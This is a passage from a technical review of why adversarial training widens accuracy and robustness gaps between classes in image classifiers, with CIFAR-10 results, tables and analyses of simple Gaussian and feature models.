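PGD training raised clean error by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for automobiles. It lowered robust error by 17.3 points for cats and 65.7 points for automobiles. The cat class therefore lost more than five times as much clean accuracy as the automobile class and gained about a quarter as much robustness.

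Clean error also rose sharply for birds, from 6.4% to 23.3%, and for deer, from 6.1% to 20.8%. For the other four classes, it rose by 4.6 to 7.7 percentage points.

Clean error and robust error rank the classes slightly differently. Deer had a lower clean error than dogs but a higher robust error, 74.7%. Deer also had the highest boundary error (robust error minus clean error) of any class, at 53.9%, compared with 47.9% for cats and 28.2% for automobiles. Cats have the highest robust error because both their boundary error and their clean error are high. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance* (2024) describes a similar pattern on training images with two single-step methods. Classes with high clean accuracy tend to have high robust accuracy, but the link is weaker for middling classes such as dog and deer.

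Xu and colleagues found much the same result with a wider network. Cats were still the worst class under attack, with a robust error of 77.2%, but their clean error rose only to 24.6%, slightly below the clean error for dogs. The pattern also appeared with ℓ2 attacks and with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. On SVHN, PGD training raised clean error from 6.1% to 19.8% for the digit 8 and from 2.7% to 6.2% for the digit 1. SVHN is weaker evidence because it has many more images of some digits than others.

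### The same weak classes in different networks

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, asked whether the weak classes depend on the network or on the way it learns. They wrote out their protocol before running the main experiments. For each network they listed how far every class lies above or below the average accuracy, and they compared two such lists $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

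$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_c u_c v_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c u_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c v_c^2}}.$$

The similarity is 1 if the same classes are above and below average in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It does not depend on the overall size of the deviations. For the clean errors of all ten classes in Xu and colleagues' two small networks, the similarity is 0.95, although the deviations are more than three times as large after PGD training.

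| Networks compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, different architectures | above 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, different architectures | above 0.83 |
| ImageNet, different architectures | above 0.88 |
| SVHN, different architectures | about 0.84 on average |
| MNIST, two small networks | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, different optimisers, learning-rate schedules and weight penalties | above 0.97 |
| ImageNet, five adversarially trained networks | above 0.92 |

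All rows except the last are for ordinary training. The low figure for MNIST probably reflects noise, since its classes hardly differ. Benz and colleagues conclude that the data causes the gap, not the architecture or the optimiser.

The weakest class can change with the kind of disturbance. Under most natural corruptions, including frost and pixelation, dogs did worse than cats. Under Gaussian noise, frogs appeared to be by far the easiest class, because the network labelled many noisy images of other things as frogs.

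Tian and colleagues trained wide residual networks with four adversarial training methods and ran five attacks on each. Cat had the lowest accuracy and automobile the highest in all 20 combinations. The mildest attack was a transfer attack, which computes perturbations on an ordinary network and applies them to the robust one. Another was their modified PGD attack, which multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax.

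| Training method | Cat, transfer attack (%) | Cat, PGD (%) | Cat, modified PGD (%) | Automobile, transfer attack (%) | Automobile, PGD (%) | Automobile, modified PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 68.3 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 87.7 | 71.6 | 72.0 |
| TRADES | 68.0 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| MART | 66.7 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 94.7 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| HE | 60.8 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 95.9 | 79.3 | 71.8 |

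(MART pays extra attention to misclassified images, and HE, short for hypersphere embedding, changes how the network computes its logits.)

For the PGD-trained network, replacing the transfer attack with PGD lowers accuracy by 43 points on cats and 16 points on automobiles. Tian and colleagues suggest that many cat images lie close to the decision boundary, where a better attack makes the most difference.

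The modified attack removes most of the apparent progress on cats. MART's advantage over PGD training falls from 10 points to 1, and HE goes from 9 points ahead of PGD training to almost 8 behind. On a typical cat image, the network spreads its probability over several animals, so the cross-entropy gradient pushes the image towards several wrong labels at once. Multiplying the logits makes the attack push mainly towards the most probable wrong label. A method that seems to help the weakest class under ordinary PGD may therefore have made that class harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust.

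### Confusion among similar classes

Most errors on CIFAR-10 confuse one animal with another or one vehicle with another. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes, where attacks almost never made a network mistake a dog for a truck. On SVHN, attacks often made a network mistake a 6 for an 8 or an 8 for a 6. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 families of five, and Benz and colleagues found that an ordinary network often confused members of the "people" family with each other but hardly ever with reptiles.

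Adversarial training seems to sharpen the division between animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compares how often attacks move images from one class to another. Attacks succeeded less often between the two groups than within either one, and the difference was clearer in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

Tian and colleagues tested how much a single similar class matters by removing it. In one network, attacks caused 200 of the 1,000 cat test images to be classified as dogs. After retraining without dogs, the network classified 119 of those 200 (about 60%) correctly under attack, but still misclassified the rest.

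In Benz and colleagues' confusion matrix, the network mistook dogs for cats about as often as cats for dogs, so the resemblance between the two cannot explain why cats do worse. But cats are also mistaken for other animals, and in the attacked cat images that Tian and colleagues counted, frog, deer and bird together accounted for more wrong labels than dog did. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found large class differences in ordinary classifiers across many datasets and architectures. It reports that in those classifiers, too, a larger number of other classes get mixed up with the hard classes. Horses and frogs are easy classes in Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained network, so being an animal is not enough to make a class hard.

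Backgrounds may also affect a class's robustness. Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat images had plain white backgrounds, so they put a white background behind all 1,000 test cats. Clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%, but robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. However, they changed only the cat images, so the white background may have worked partly as a hint that the picture showed a cat.

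Benz and colleagues tested whether fragile features cause the gap between classes. They built one training set from the features an ordinary network relies on and another from the features an adversarially trained network relies on. Networks trained on either set had unequal class accuracies, which suggests that fragile features are not the main cause.

### Gaps on six datasets

Tian and colleagues also measured how much the gap varies between datasets. The table shows the accuracy on the best class minus the accuracy on the worst, for ordinary networks on clean images and for adversarially trained networks under attack.

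| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean images (points) | Adversarial training, attacked images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The CIFAR-10 network here is a smaller ResNet-18, so its gap is larger than the 46.3 points in Tian and colleagues' other PGD-trained network. The rows are not fully comparable because the perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 on the four datasets in the middle rows and 0.007 (less than 2/255) on ImageNet, where training also used single-step attacks.

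On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the gap is five to seven times as large in the second column as in the first. On the other three datasets, it is at most one and a half times as large. Part of the reason is that an ordinary network gets nearly every MNIST digit right, so no class can be much less accurate than the others. On harder datasets, ordinary networks make enough mistakes for large gaps to appear without adversarial training.

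The ImageNet figures are rough. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Tian and colleagues plotted 12 randomly chosen classes, and the ranges in the table appear to come from the same samples. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so each class's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, and the accuracies of 12 equally hard classes would typically span about 20 points by chance. The gap in ordinary networks is still real and large. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 100% on its best ImageNet class and 16% on its worst.

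### Does adversarial training create the gap or enlarge it?

Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes negligible after ordinary training, while Benz and colleagues see a clear gap that they say adversarial training enlarges. Their measurements after ordinary training are similar. Clean error in Xu and colleagues' network ranges from 1.8% to 11.3% across classes. Benz and colleagues' network has an average accuracy of 92.9%, with the worst class about 9 points lower. After adversarial training, their worst class is about 30 points below the average on clean images and slightly further below it under attack.

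Whether the gap grows depends on the measure. The next table uses Xu and colleagues' figures to compare cats with automobiles in four ways. The odds of a correct answer are the number of images the network gets right divided by the number it gets wrong. For the ordinary network, the odds are about 55 for automobiles and 7.8 for cats.

| Cat compared with automobile | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
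|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in error (points) | 9.5 | 28.7 | 48.4 |
| Cat error divided by automobile error | 6.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Automobile accuracy divided by cat accuracy | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Automobile odds divided by cat odds | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

PGD training triples the clean gap in percentage points. The ratio of errors shrinks slightly, and shrinks a lot under attack, while the ratio of accuracies grows. These ratios move in opposite directions because two errors close to 100% must have a ratio close to 1, and so must two accuracies close to 100%. The odds ratio has no such limit, and it rises only modestly. Even that rise is uncertain, because the ordinary network misclassified only 18 automobiles. The true value of its odds ratio, measured at 6.3, could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 to 10.

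Adversarial training raised the average clean error across all ten classes from 5.8% to 16.2%, a factor of 2.8. If every class's error had grown by that factor, the gap between the best and worst classes would have widened from 9.5 to 26.7 points. It actually widened to 28.7. Benz and colleagues' networks behave similarly, with a clean error on cats about 2.3 times the average before adversarial training and about 2.4 times afterwards. A uniform proportional rise in error would therefore produce most of the widening, which favours Benz and colleagues' reading.

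A uniform rise in error does not explain everything, though. After ordinary training, birds and horses had clean errors of 6.4% and 5.2%, a difference well within sampling error. After PGD training, their errors were 23.3% and 9.8%. In Xu and colleagues' wider network, they rose similarly, from 6.4% and 4.6% to 21.4% and 9.4%. PGD training thus produced a large gap between classes that had been about equally easy, which also partly supports Xu and colleagues' view.

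The choice of test images matters as much as the choice of measure. Under attack, the ordinary network gets every image wrong, so all ten classes have the same accuracy of zero. PGD training improves every class, but by different amounts, and this creates the entire gap of 48.4 points.

Tian and colleagues change both the training method and the test images in their comparison. The variance across classes on CIFAR-10 rises from 10.75 to 284.43, a factor of about 26 (they write 28). Xu and colleagues' figures separate the two changes. The variance is 8 for ordinary training on clean images, 85 for PGD training on clean images and 243 for PGD training under attack.

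A more informative experiment would compare networks with the same average accuracy. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) does this for differentially private training, which limits how much a network can learn from any single image and also lowers accuracy. Cat was again the worst class on CIFAR-10, but when private and ordinary networks had similar overall accuracy, the private ones showed no sign of a larger gap. The equivalent test for PGD training would use an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of about 84%, perhaps one stopped early. The three groups compared only fully trained networks. Xu and colleagues used a mathematical model of two classes, not an experiment, to answer whether the wider gap simply follows from lower average accuracy.

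### GF-Score: 22 public models in 2026

In April 2026 Shah and colleagues examined 22 robust models from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Their GF-Score needs no attacks. It splits by class an earlier measure that Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, defined for a whole network. The score of an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x),\;0\Big\},$$

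where $p_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the correct class has 0.7 and its closest rival 0.3, the score is $1.253 \times 0.4$, or about 0.50. A misclassified image scores zero. The score of a class is the average over its images.

Li and colleagues present the average score as a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Their proof uses the fact that if a quantity between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise, shifting the centre of the noise by a distance $r$ changes the average by at most $r\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Removing an average lead of $m$ therefore takes a shift of at least $m\sqrt{\pi/2}$.

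The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the noise in the proof is the random input from which a generative model produces its images. The proof therefore limits the effect of shifting that input, not the effect of changing pixels. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, so the smallest harmful perturbation stays the same. With softmax outputs, however, this raises the score of almost every correctly classified image to about 1.25, even for an ordinary network that a much smaller perturbation can fool. On the 20 generated images that Li and colleagues checked, the score was still below the size of the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for a robust network. It is safest to treat the score as a measure of how confidently the network prefers the right answer.

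Robust accuracy is measured at one fixed attack budget, whereas the GREAT Score averages a margin over all images. Suppose half the images in one class have a true margin of 1 and the rest have 0, while every image in another class has 0.5. Both classes average 0.5, but at a budget of 0.4 the first has 50% robust accuracy and the second has 100%. In practice, two of the CIFAR-10 models have similar robust accuracies at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (74.50% and 72.91%) but very different scores (0.111 and 0.488).

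Cat and dog are also the weakest classes by this different measure. Cat has the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dog has the lowest in the other four. In those four, the scores for cat and dog differ by at most 0.015, much less than the 0.069 that Shah and colleagues allow for sampling error with 1,000 images per class. Automobile has the highest score in ten models, horse in five and truck in two. Several of the 17 models come from the same research teams, so they are not independent evidence.

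Shah and colleagues also find that models with higher overall scores tend to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. The choice between absolute and relative measures matters here too. The averages below, from their results, compare the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench and the five with the lowest.

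| CIFAR-10 models | Best minus worst class score | Gini coefficient | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest robust accuracy | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Five with the lowest robust accuracy | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The more robust models have a wider range but less relative inequality, and their worst class scores three times as high. A network that is more confident overall usually has larger scores and larger differences between them, so a wider range does not mean that the weakest class scores lower. Across the five ImageNet models, the range also widens, from 1.13 to 1.23, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30 as the overall score rises from 0.28 to 0.55. In two of the five, the worst class scores 0.000, which means that the network misclassified nearly all of that class's unperturbed images or classified them correctly by very small margins.

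## Why some classes lose more: explanations from small models

PGD training lowers clean accuracy more for cats than for automobiles, and it improves robustness less for cats. Several research groups have tried to explain this with models of two or three classes that are simple enough to solve exactly. Each model makes one class harder than another for a different reason: its examples vary more, it has fewer examples, its robust features are less reliable, or other classes resemble it more closely.

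### Unequal spread

Xu and colleagues consider two equally common classes with normally distributed features. Each feature has mean $-\eta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the easy class, and mean $+\eta$ and standard deviation $K\sigma$ in the hard class, with $K > 1$. They compare the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs with the one that makes the fewest under an ℓ∞ attack of size $\varepsilon < \eta$.

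Both classifiers give every feature the same weight, so they differ only in where they put the boundary, and a single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier assigns inputs above a threshold $t$ to the hard class. Average error is lowest where the two densities are equal:

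$$\phi(t+2) = \tfrac12\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-2}{2}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Taking logarithms gives $3t^2 + 20t + 12 = 8\log 2$, and the relevant solution is $t \approx -0.34$. The threshold is closer to the easy class because the hard class spreads further into the middle.

An attack of size 1 pushes easy inputs up by 1 and hard inputs down by 1. The means become −1 and +1, but the standard deviations stay the same. The equation is now $3t^2 + 10t + 3 = 8\log 2$, which gives $t \approx 0.24$. The threshold moves because, at its old position, the density is 0.32 for attacked easy inputs and 0.16 for attacked hard inputs. Moving it slightly to the right therefore corrects about two easy inputs for each hard input it misclassifies.

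| Error (%) | Ordinary threshold, −0.34 | Robust threshold, 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, clean | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Hard class, clean | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| Average, clean | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Easy class, attacked | 25.5 | 10.8 |
| Hard class, attacked | 25.1 | 35.2 |
| Average, attacked | 25.3 | 23.0 |

Average clean error rises by only 1.6 points, but the gap in clean error between the classes grows from 7.3 points to 17.6. If both errors had risen in proportion to the average, the gap would have reached only 8.6 points, so lower average accuracy does not fully explain the wider gap in this model. Under attack, the two classes have almost equal error rates with the ordinary threshold, but their error rates differ by 24 points with the robust threshold.

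The general formula for the threshold with one feature is

$$t(\eta) = -\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,\eta + K\sqrt{\frac{4\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{K^2-1}}.$$

Training against an attack replaces $\eta$ with $\eta - \varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues prove that this always moves the threshold towards the hard class. (They also state in the proof that the threshold stays on the easy side of zero, which is false in the example above, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.) In simulations with two features, the boundary moved the same way for logistic regression and for a small neural network.

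In the model, the easy class becomes more accurate on clean inputs and the hard class becomes less robust, whereas PGD training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy for every class. Xu and colleagues address the loss of clean accuracy by adding weak features like those in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

Suppose the example also has 48 weak features, with means of ±0.5 and the same standard deviations as before. The ordinary classifier uses them all and has clean errors of 0.2% on the easy class and 0.5% on the hard class, but an attack of size 1 raises these to almost 100% and 75%. The robust classifier ignores the weak features, so its errors are those in the right-hand column of the table. Compared with the ordinary classifier, its clean error is 1 point higher on the easy class and 18 points higher on the hard class, while its robust error is 89 and 40 points lower.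 Both classes now lose clean accuracy and gain robustness, and the hard class loses more and gains less, as on CIFAR-10. This result requires many weak features. With only 20, both classifiers have a clean error of 1.3% on the easy class.

A more serious problem is that the best classifier for classes with unequal spread is not linear. Suppose there are 100 features with means of ±0.2 instead of one with means of ±2. The best linear classifier has the same error rates as before. But a classifier that averages the squares of the features can recognise the hard class by its spread alone, because the average is about 4 in the hard class and 1 in the easy class, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.15. It makes fewer than one error in a thousand on either class, even under the equivalent attack of 0.1 per feature. With many features, the gap therefore comes from restricting the classifier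 to a linear boundary, a restriction that deep networks do not have.

### Unequal class sizes

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, study two normally distributed classes with different means but the same spread (a shared covariance matrix). The majority class is $R$ times as common as the minority class. The best classifier for such data is linear with or without an attack, so the objection to Xu and colleagues' model does not apply.

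The clean errors of the best robust classifier are

$$\Pr\!\left(Z < -D + \frac{\log R}{s}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\!\left(Z < -D - \frac{\log R}{s}\right)$$

for the minority and majority classes, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. $D$ is half the distance between the class means on clean inputs, and $s$ is the full distance that remains after the attack used in training. Both are in standard deviations, measured along the direction of the classifier's weights. Without an attack, $s$ is simply $2D$.

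Adversarial training changes these errors in two ways. First, it turns the weights away from the best direction for clean inputs, typically by dropping weak features, which lowers $D$ and raises the error of both classes. Second, it shrinks $s$, which Hu and colleagues call a reduction of norm because $s$ is the length of the weight vector in their solution. A smaller $s$ makes $\log R / s$ larger, so the boundary moves towards the minority class. This happens because the classifier's decision depends on both the evidence in an input and how common each class is, and class frequencies count for more when an attack weakens the evidence.

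If the classes are equally common, $\log R$ is zero, so only the change of direction matters and both classes lose the same amount of clean accuracy. With a single feature, the direction cannot change, so only the effect of class imbalance remains. For example, with means of ±2, standard deviations of 1, and a majority class three times as common as the minority, ordinary training gives clean errors of 4.2% on the minority class and 1.1% on the majority class. Training against an attack of size 1 raises the minority error to 7.3% and lowers the majority error to 0.5%.

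Hu and colleagues' example combines both effects. It has four strong features with means of ±1 and 48 weak features with means of ±0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack budget is 0.75. With equal class sizes, adversarial training raises the clean error of both classes from 0.003% to 2.3%. If the majority class is instead $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as common as the minority class, the ordinary classifier still misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand examples from either class. For the robust classifier, $D = 2$ and $s = 1$, so $\log R/s$ is also 2. Its clean error is $\Pr(Z<0)$, or 50%, on the minority class and $\Pr(Z<-4)$, or 0.003%, on the majority class.

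Hu and colleagues analyse only clean accuracy, but in the same example the robust classifier does worse under attack, misclassifying 93% of the minority class. Its average robust error is 11.7%, hardly better than the 11.9% it would get by always predicting the majority class.

They also prove that the clean gap widens further as the imbalance grows, as long as no class has a clean error above 50%. The equation for the robust weights has the same form as linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A larger attack budget acts as a stronger penalty, so it reduces the norm of the weights.

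These results depend on the data being normally distributed. Hu and colleagues also analyse Cauchy distributions, where extreme values are much more common. If the imbalance is large enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier always predict the majority class, because no input provides enough evidence to outweigh the difference in frequency. At smaller imbalances, adversarial training narrows the gap if the centres of the two distributions are far enough apart.

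In experiments, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between classes of unequal size in artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effect grew with the imbalance in the artificial data and MNIST. For cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, it almost vanished when one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the ordinary classifier already got hardly any of the minority class right. Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves more like a heavy-tailed distribution, and they found its images more scattered than MNIST's. Contrary to the theory, adversarial training also changed the gap between cats and dogs when the classes were the same size. The researchers attribute this to cats being harder to learn, but a model with equal covariances leaves out that kind of difference.

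Class imbalance cannot cause the gap between classes on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where all classes are the same size, but it may contribute on SVHN, where class sizes differ.

### Less reliable robust features

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, also start from the feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one reliable feature and many weak ones. In the original, the reliable feature matches the label equally often in both classes. Wei and colleagues let it match with probability $p_+$ in the easy class and a lower probability $p_-$ in the hard class. Their classifier predicts the sign of

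$$x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w},$$

where $x_1$ is the reliable feature and the other $d$ features are weak, with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The larger $w$ is, the more the classifier relies on $x_1$. Its clean accuracy on class $y$ is

$$A_y(w) = p_y \Pr\!\left(Z < \frac{d\eta + w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p_y)\Pr\!\left(Z < \frac{d\eta - w}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The first term covers inputs on which $x_1$ agrees with the label, and the second covers inputs on which it disagrees and the weak features have to outweigh it. An attack of size $2\eta$ reverses the means of the weak features, so replacing $\eta$ with $-\eta$ gives robust accuracy.

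Four theorems follow from these formulas. For every $w$, the easy class has higher clean and robust accuracy. Stronger training increases the best $w$, which for a training budget $\varepsilon < \eta$ is

$$w(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)}\log\frac{p_+ + p_-}{2 - p_+ - p_-}.$$

Each class's clean accuracy peaks at $w = \frac{1}{2\eta}\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$. This value is smaller for the hard class, so the hard class starts losing clean accuracy first as $w$ grows. The last theorem shows that once $w$ passes the easy class's peak, any increase lowers clean accuracy more for the hard class than for the easy class. It also shows that increasing $w$ from any value raises robust accuracy less for the hard class.

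This example uses $p_+ = 0.85$ and $p_- = 0.70$, the values in Wei and colleagues' illustration, with 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.2$. Increasing the training budget from 0 to 0.18 raises the best $w$ from 3.1 to 30.9. The robust accuracies below are for an attack of size 0.4.

| Training budget | Easy class, clean (%) | Hard class, clean (%) | Easy class, robust (%) | Hard class, robust (%) |
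|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.18 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 73.3 | 60.4 |

Adversarial training lowers the hard class's clean accuracy by 24 points and raises its robust accuracy by 57, while the easy class loses 11 and gains 69. Before adversarial training, the two classes have almost the same accuracy because the weak features correct most of the mistakes that the reliable feature would cause. As $w$ grows, both clean and robust accuracy approach 85% for the easy class and 70% for the hard class, so the gap between the classes can never exceed 15 points in this example.

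This could explain why birds and horses in CIFAR-10 had similar clean errors after ordinary training in Xu and colleagues' networks, but very different ones after PGD training. The ordinary network may have recognised birds mainly by weak features and horses by more robust ones. But nobody has measured the reliability of these features directly, and the values 0.85 and 0.70 are assumptions.

Wei and colleagues instead tested whether stronger training affects the classes as the theorems predict. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 1 to 8. Consistent with the last theorem, easy classes became more robust and lost little clean accuracy, while hard classes lost much more clean accuracy and gained only a little robustness.

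According to the theorem, a larger training budget always makes the hard class at least somewhat more robust. But in another of their experiments, which used PGD training, budgets above 8/255 made several hard classes less robust when average robustness was near its peak. This can happen in the unequal-spread model. In the one-feature example, training for an attack of size 1.5 moves the threshold from 0.24 to 0.68, which raises the hard class's error under an attack of size 1 from 35.2% to 43.7%.

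### Similar neighbours

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that a class is hard mainly because other classes are close to it. Their theorems use two classes with unequal spread, as in Xu and colleagues' model, but vary the distance between the means. The hard class's error and the gap between the two classes' errors both shrink as the means move apart, with or without an attack. If the means in the one-feature example are ±3 instead of ±2, an attack of size 1 moves them to ±2, and the robust errors after robust training are 4.8% and 12.1%. That is a gap of 7.3 points, compared with 24.4 points with the original means.

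With only two classes, each is as far from the other, so distance cannot explain why one is harder. In these theorems, the hard class is still hard because its variance is larger. Lee and colleagues therefore add an example with three normal distributions of equal variance on a line. The middle class is the hardest because it has a neighbour on each side.

Suppose the three means are −3, 0 and 3, every standard deviation is 1, and the classes are equally common. Boundaries at −1.5 and 1.5 minimise clean error, which is 6.7% for each outer class and 13.4% for the middle one. An attack of size 0.5 raises these errors to 15.9% and 31.7%, so the gap more than doubles even though the classes are equally common and have the same spread. The same boundaries also minimise robust error at this attack size, so robust training leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

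Above a budget of about 0.85, the classifier with the lowest average robust error has a single boundary at 0 and never predicts the middle class. At a budget of 1, keeping the two boundaries gives an average robust error of 41%. Replacing them with the single boundary lowers it to 35%, even though the classifier then gets every middle input wrong. Training with cross-entropy may not switch this suddenly. But the example shows, in extreme form, that the minimax objective can lower the average error by raising the error on one class.

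Lee and colleagues trained two TRADES networks on five CIFAR-10 classes each to test how a class's neighbours affect its robustness. One network learned cat, horse, deer, dog and bird, and the other learned cat, airplane, ship, truck and automobile. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy among the animals and the highest among the vehicles. Both networks used the same cat images, so no fixed property of those images can explain the change in rank. In the second network, the vehicles had other vehicles as neighbours, while cat had no similar class.

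Another experiment used two-class problems that paired birds with deer, horses or trucks. Deer, horses and trucks were about equally hard to classify when paired with each other, so differences in their own difficulty should matter little. Deer were the closest to birds and trucks the furthest. As the distance grew, accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank, for both ordinary and robust classifiers. The difference between the ordinary and robust gaps also shrank, which suggests that adversarial training widens the gap most when the classes are similar.

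In a third comparison, Lee and colleagues looked at all ten classes. They used the numbers in a TRADES network's next-to-last layer as each image's features. A class's centre is the average of its images' features, and its variance is their average squared distance from that centre. Classes whose centres were further on average from the other centres had higher robust accuracy. Variance had no apparent relation to accuracy.

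This is weaker evidence than the five-class experiment. The network learned its features by being trained to separate the classes, so two centres may be close because that training failed. The short distance would then be a result of the class's difficulty, not its cause. Variance in these features is also not the same as variance in the original images, so cat photographs may still vary more than others. With only ten classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

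### Which explanations fit CIFAR-10

Of these explanations, similarity to other classes has the best support. The five-class experiment changed cat's rank without changing the cat images, and most errors on CIFAR-10 are between similar classes. Leaving out dogs, as Tian and colleagues did, also made many attacked cats recognisable again.

Having less reliable features may be the same problem as being similar to other classes. Pointed ears and fur reliably distinguish a cat from a truck but are much less useful for distinguishing it from a dog. The probability $p_y$ in Wei and colleagues' model therefore depends on which other classes the network has to tell apart, and it tends to be lower for a class that closely resembles another.

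Together, the two explanations also account for the loss of clean accuracy, which the three-class example does not explain at small budgets. Suppose weak features double the distances between classes, so the class means are −6, 0 and 6 for an ordinary classifier. Its clean error is then 0.1% for the outer classes and 0.3% for the middle one. If robust training discards the weak features, these errors rise to 6.7% and 13.4%. Every class loses clean accuracy, but the middle class loses twice as much as the others because it has two neighbours.

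Unequal spread may still contribute. The white backgrounds that made cats more robust in Tian and colleagues' experiments may have worked partly by reducing variation within the class. Spread could also help explain why cats do worse than dogs even though networks confuse each with the other about equally often.

None of these models explains the whole ranking. Horses and frogs, for example, are easy classes even though their neighbouring classes are also animals. The ten robust accuracies in Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained network also form two clusters, with four classes between 25% and 39% and six between 57% and 72%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes a similar two-peaked pattern and leaves its cause to future work.

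### What linear models leave out

In all these models, the features and their distributions are fixed, and the classifier only weights them. A deep network learns its own features, and PGD training changes which ones it learns. Two classes that overlap in one network's features may be well separated in another's, so distances and variances depend on the network as well as the data.

Two-class results can also fail with more classes. Hu and colleagues point out that with three or more classes, even a linear classifier divides the space into irregular regions whose probabilities usually have no simple formula. Lee and colleagues prove that, for two classes with equal variance, training one class with a larger perturbation budget lowers that class's clean error. They found the same in experiments with birds and cats, using both TRADES and PGD training. But with all ten classes and PGD training,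 giving the hard classes larger budgets reduced worst-class accuracy. They suggest that a third class can take over the region around the clean images.

The models also assume unlimited training data, so their training and test accuracy are the same, whereas on CIFAR-10 the two differ greatly. Most of the robust errors of Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network come from a failure to generalise, and a full explanation of the class gap would have to include why this failure is worse for some classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives an upper bound on the worst class's robust error on new data. It also trains networks with a penalty on the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The bound limits the worst class's error but does not explain why that class is usually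 cat.

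## What stronger training does to each class

In Xu and colleagues' two-class model, a larger training budget always makes the hard class less robust, but in Wei and colleagues' feature model, it always makes that class at least slightly more robust. Two groups varied the training budget on CIFAR-10, and their results also seem to conflict at first.

### A sweep from 4/255 to 16/255

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), Ma, Wang and Liu trained ResNet18, ResNet50 and a wide residual network with PGD, each at budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They tested all the networks with FGSM, 20-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks at 16/255 and 20/255. Both test budgets are at least twice the usual 8/255 and at least as large as any budget used in training.

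They report per-class figures only for ResNet50 under FGSM at 16/255. The average and variance cover all ten classes, and the variance is in squared percentage points.

| Training budget | Cat (%) | Deer (%) | Horse (%) | Ship (%) | Average (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 124 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 236 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 315 |
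| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 389 |

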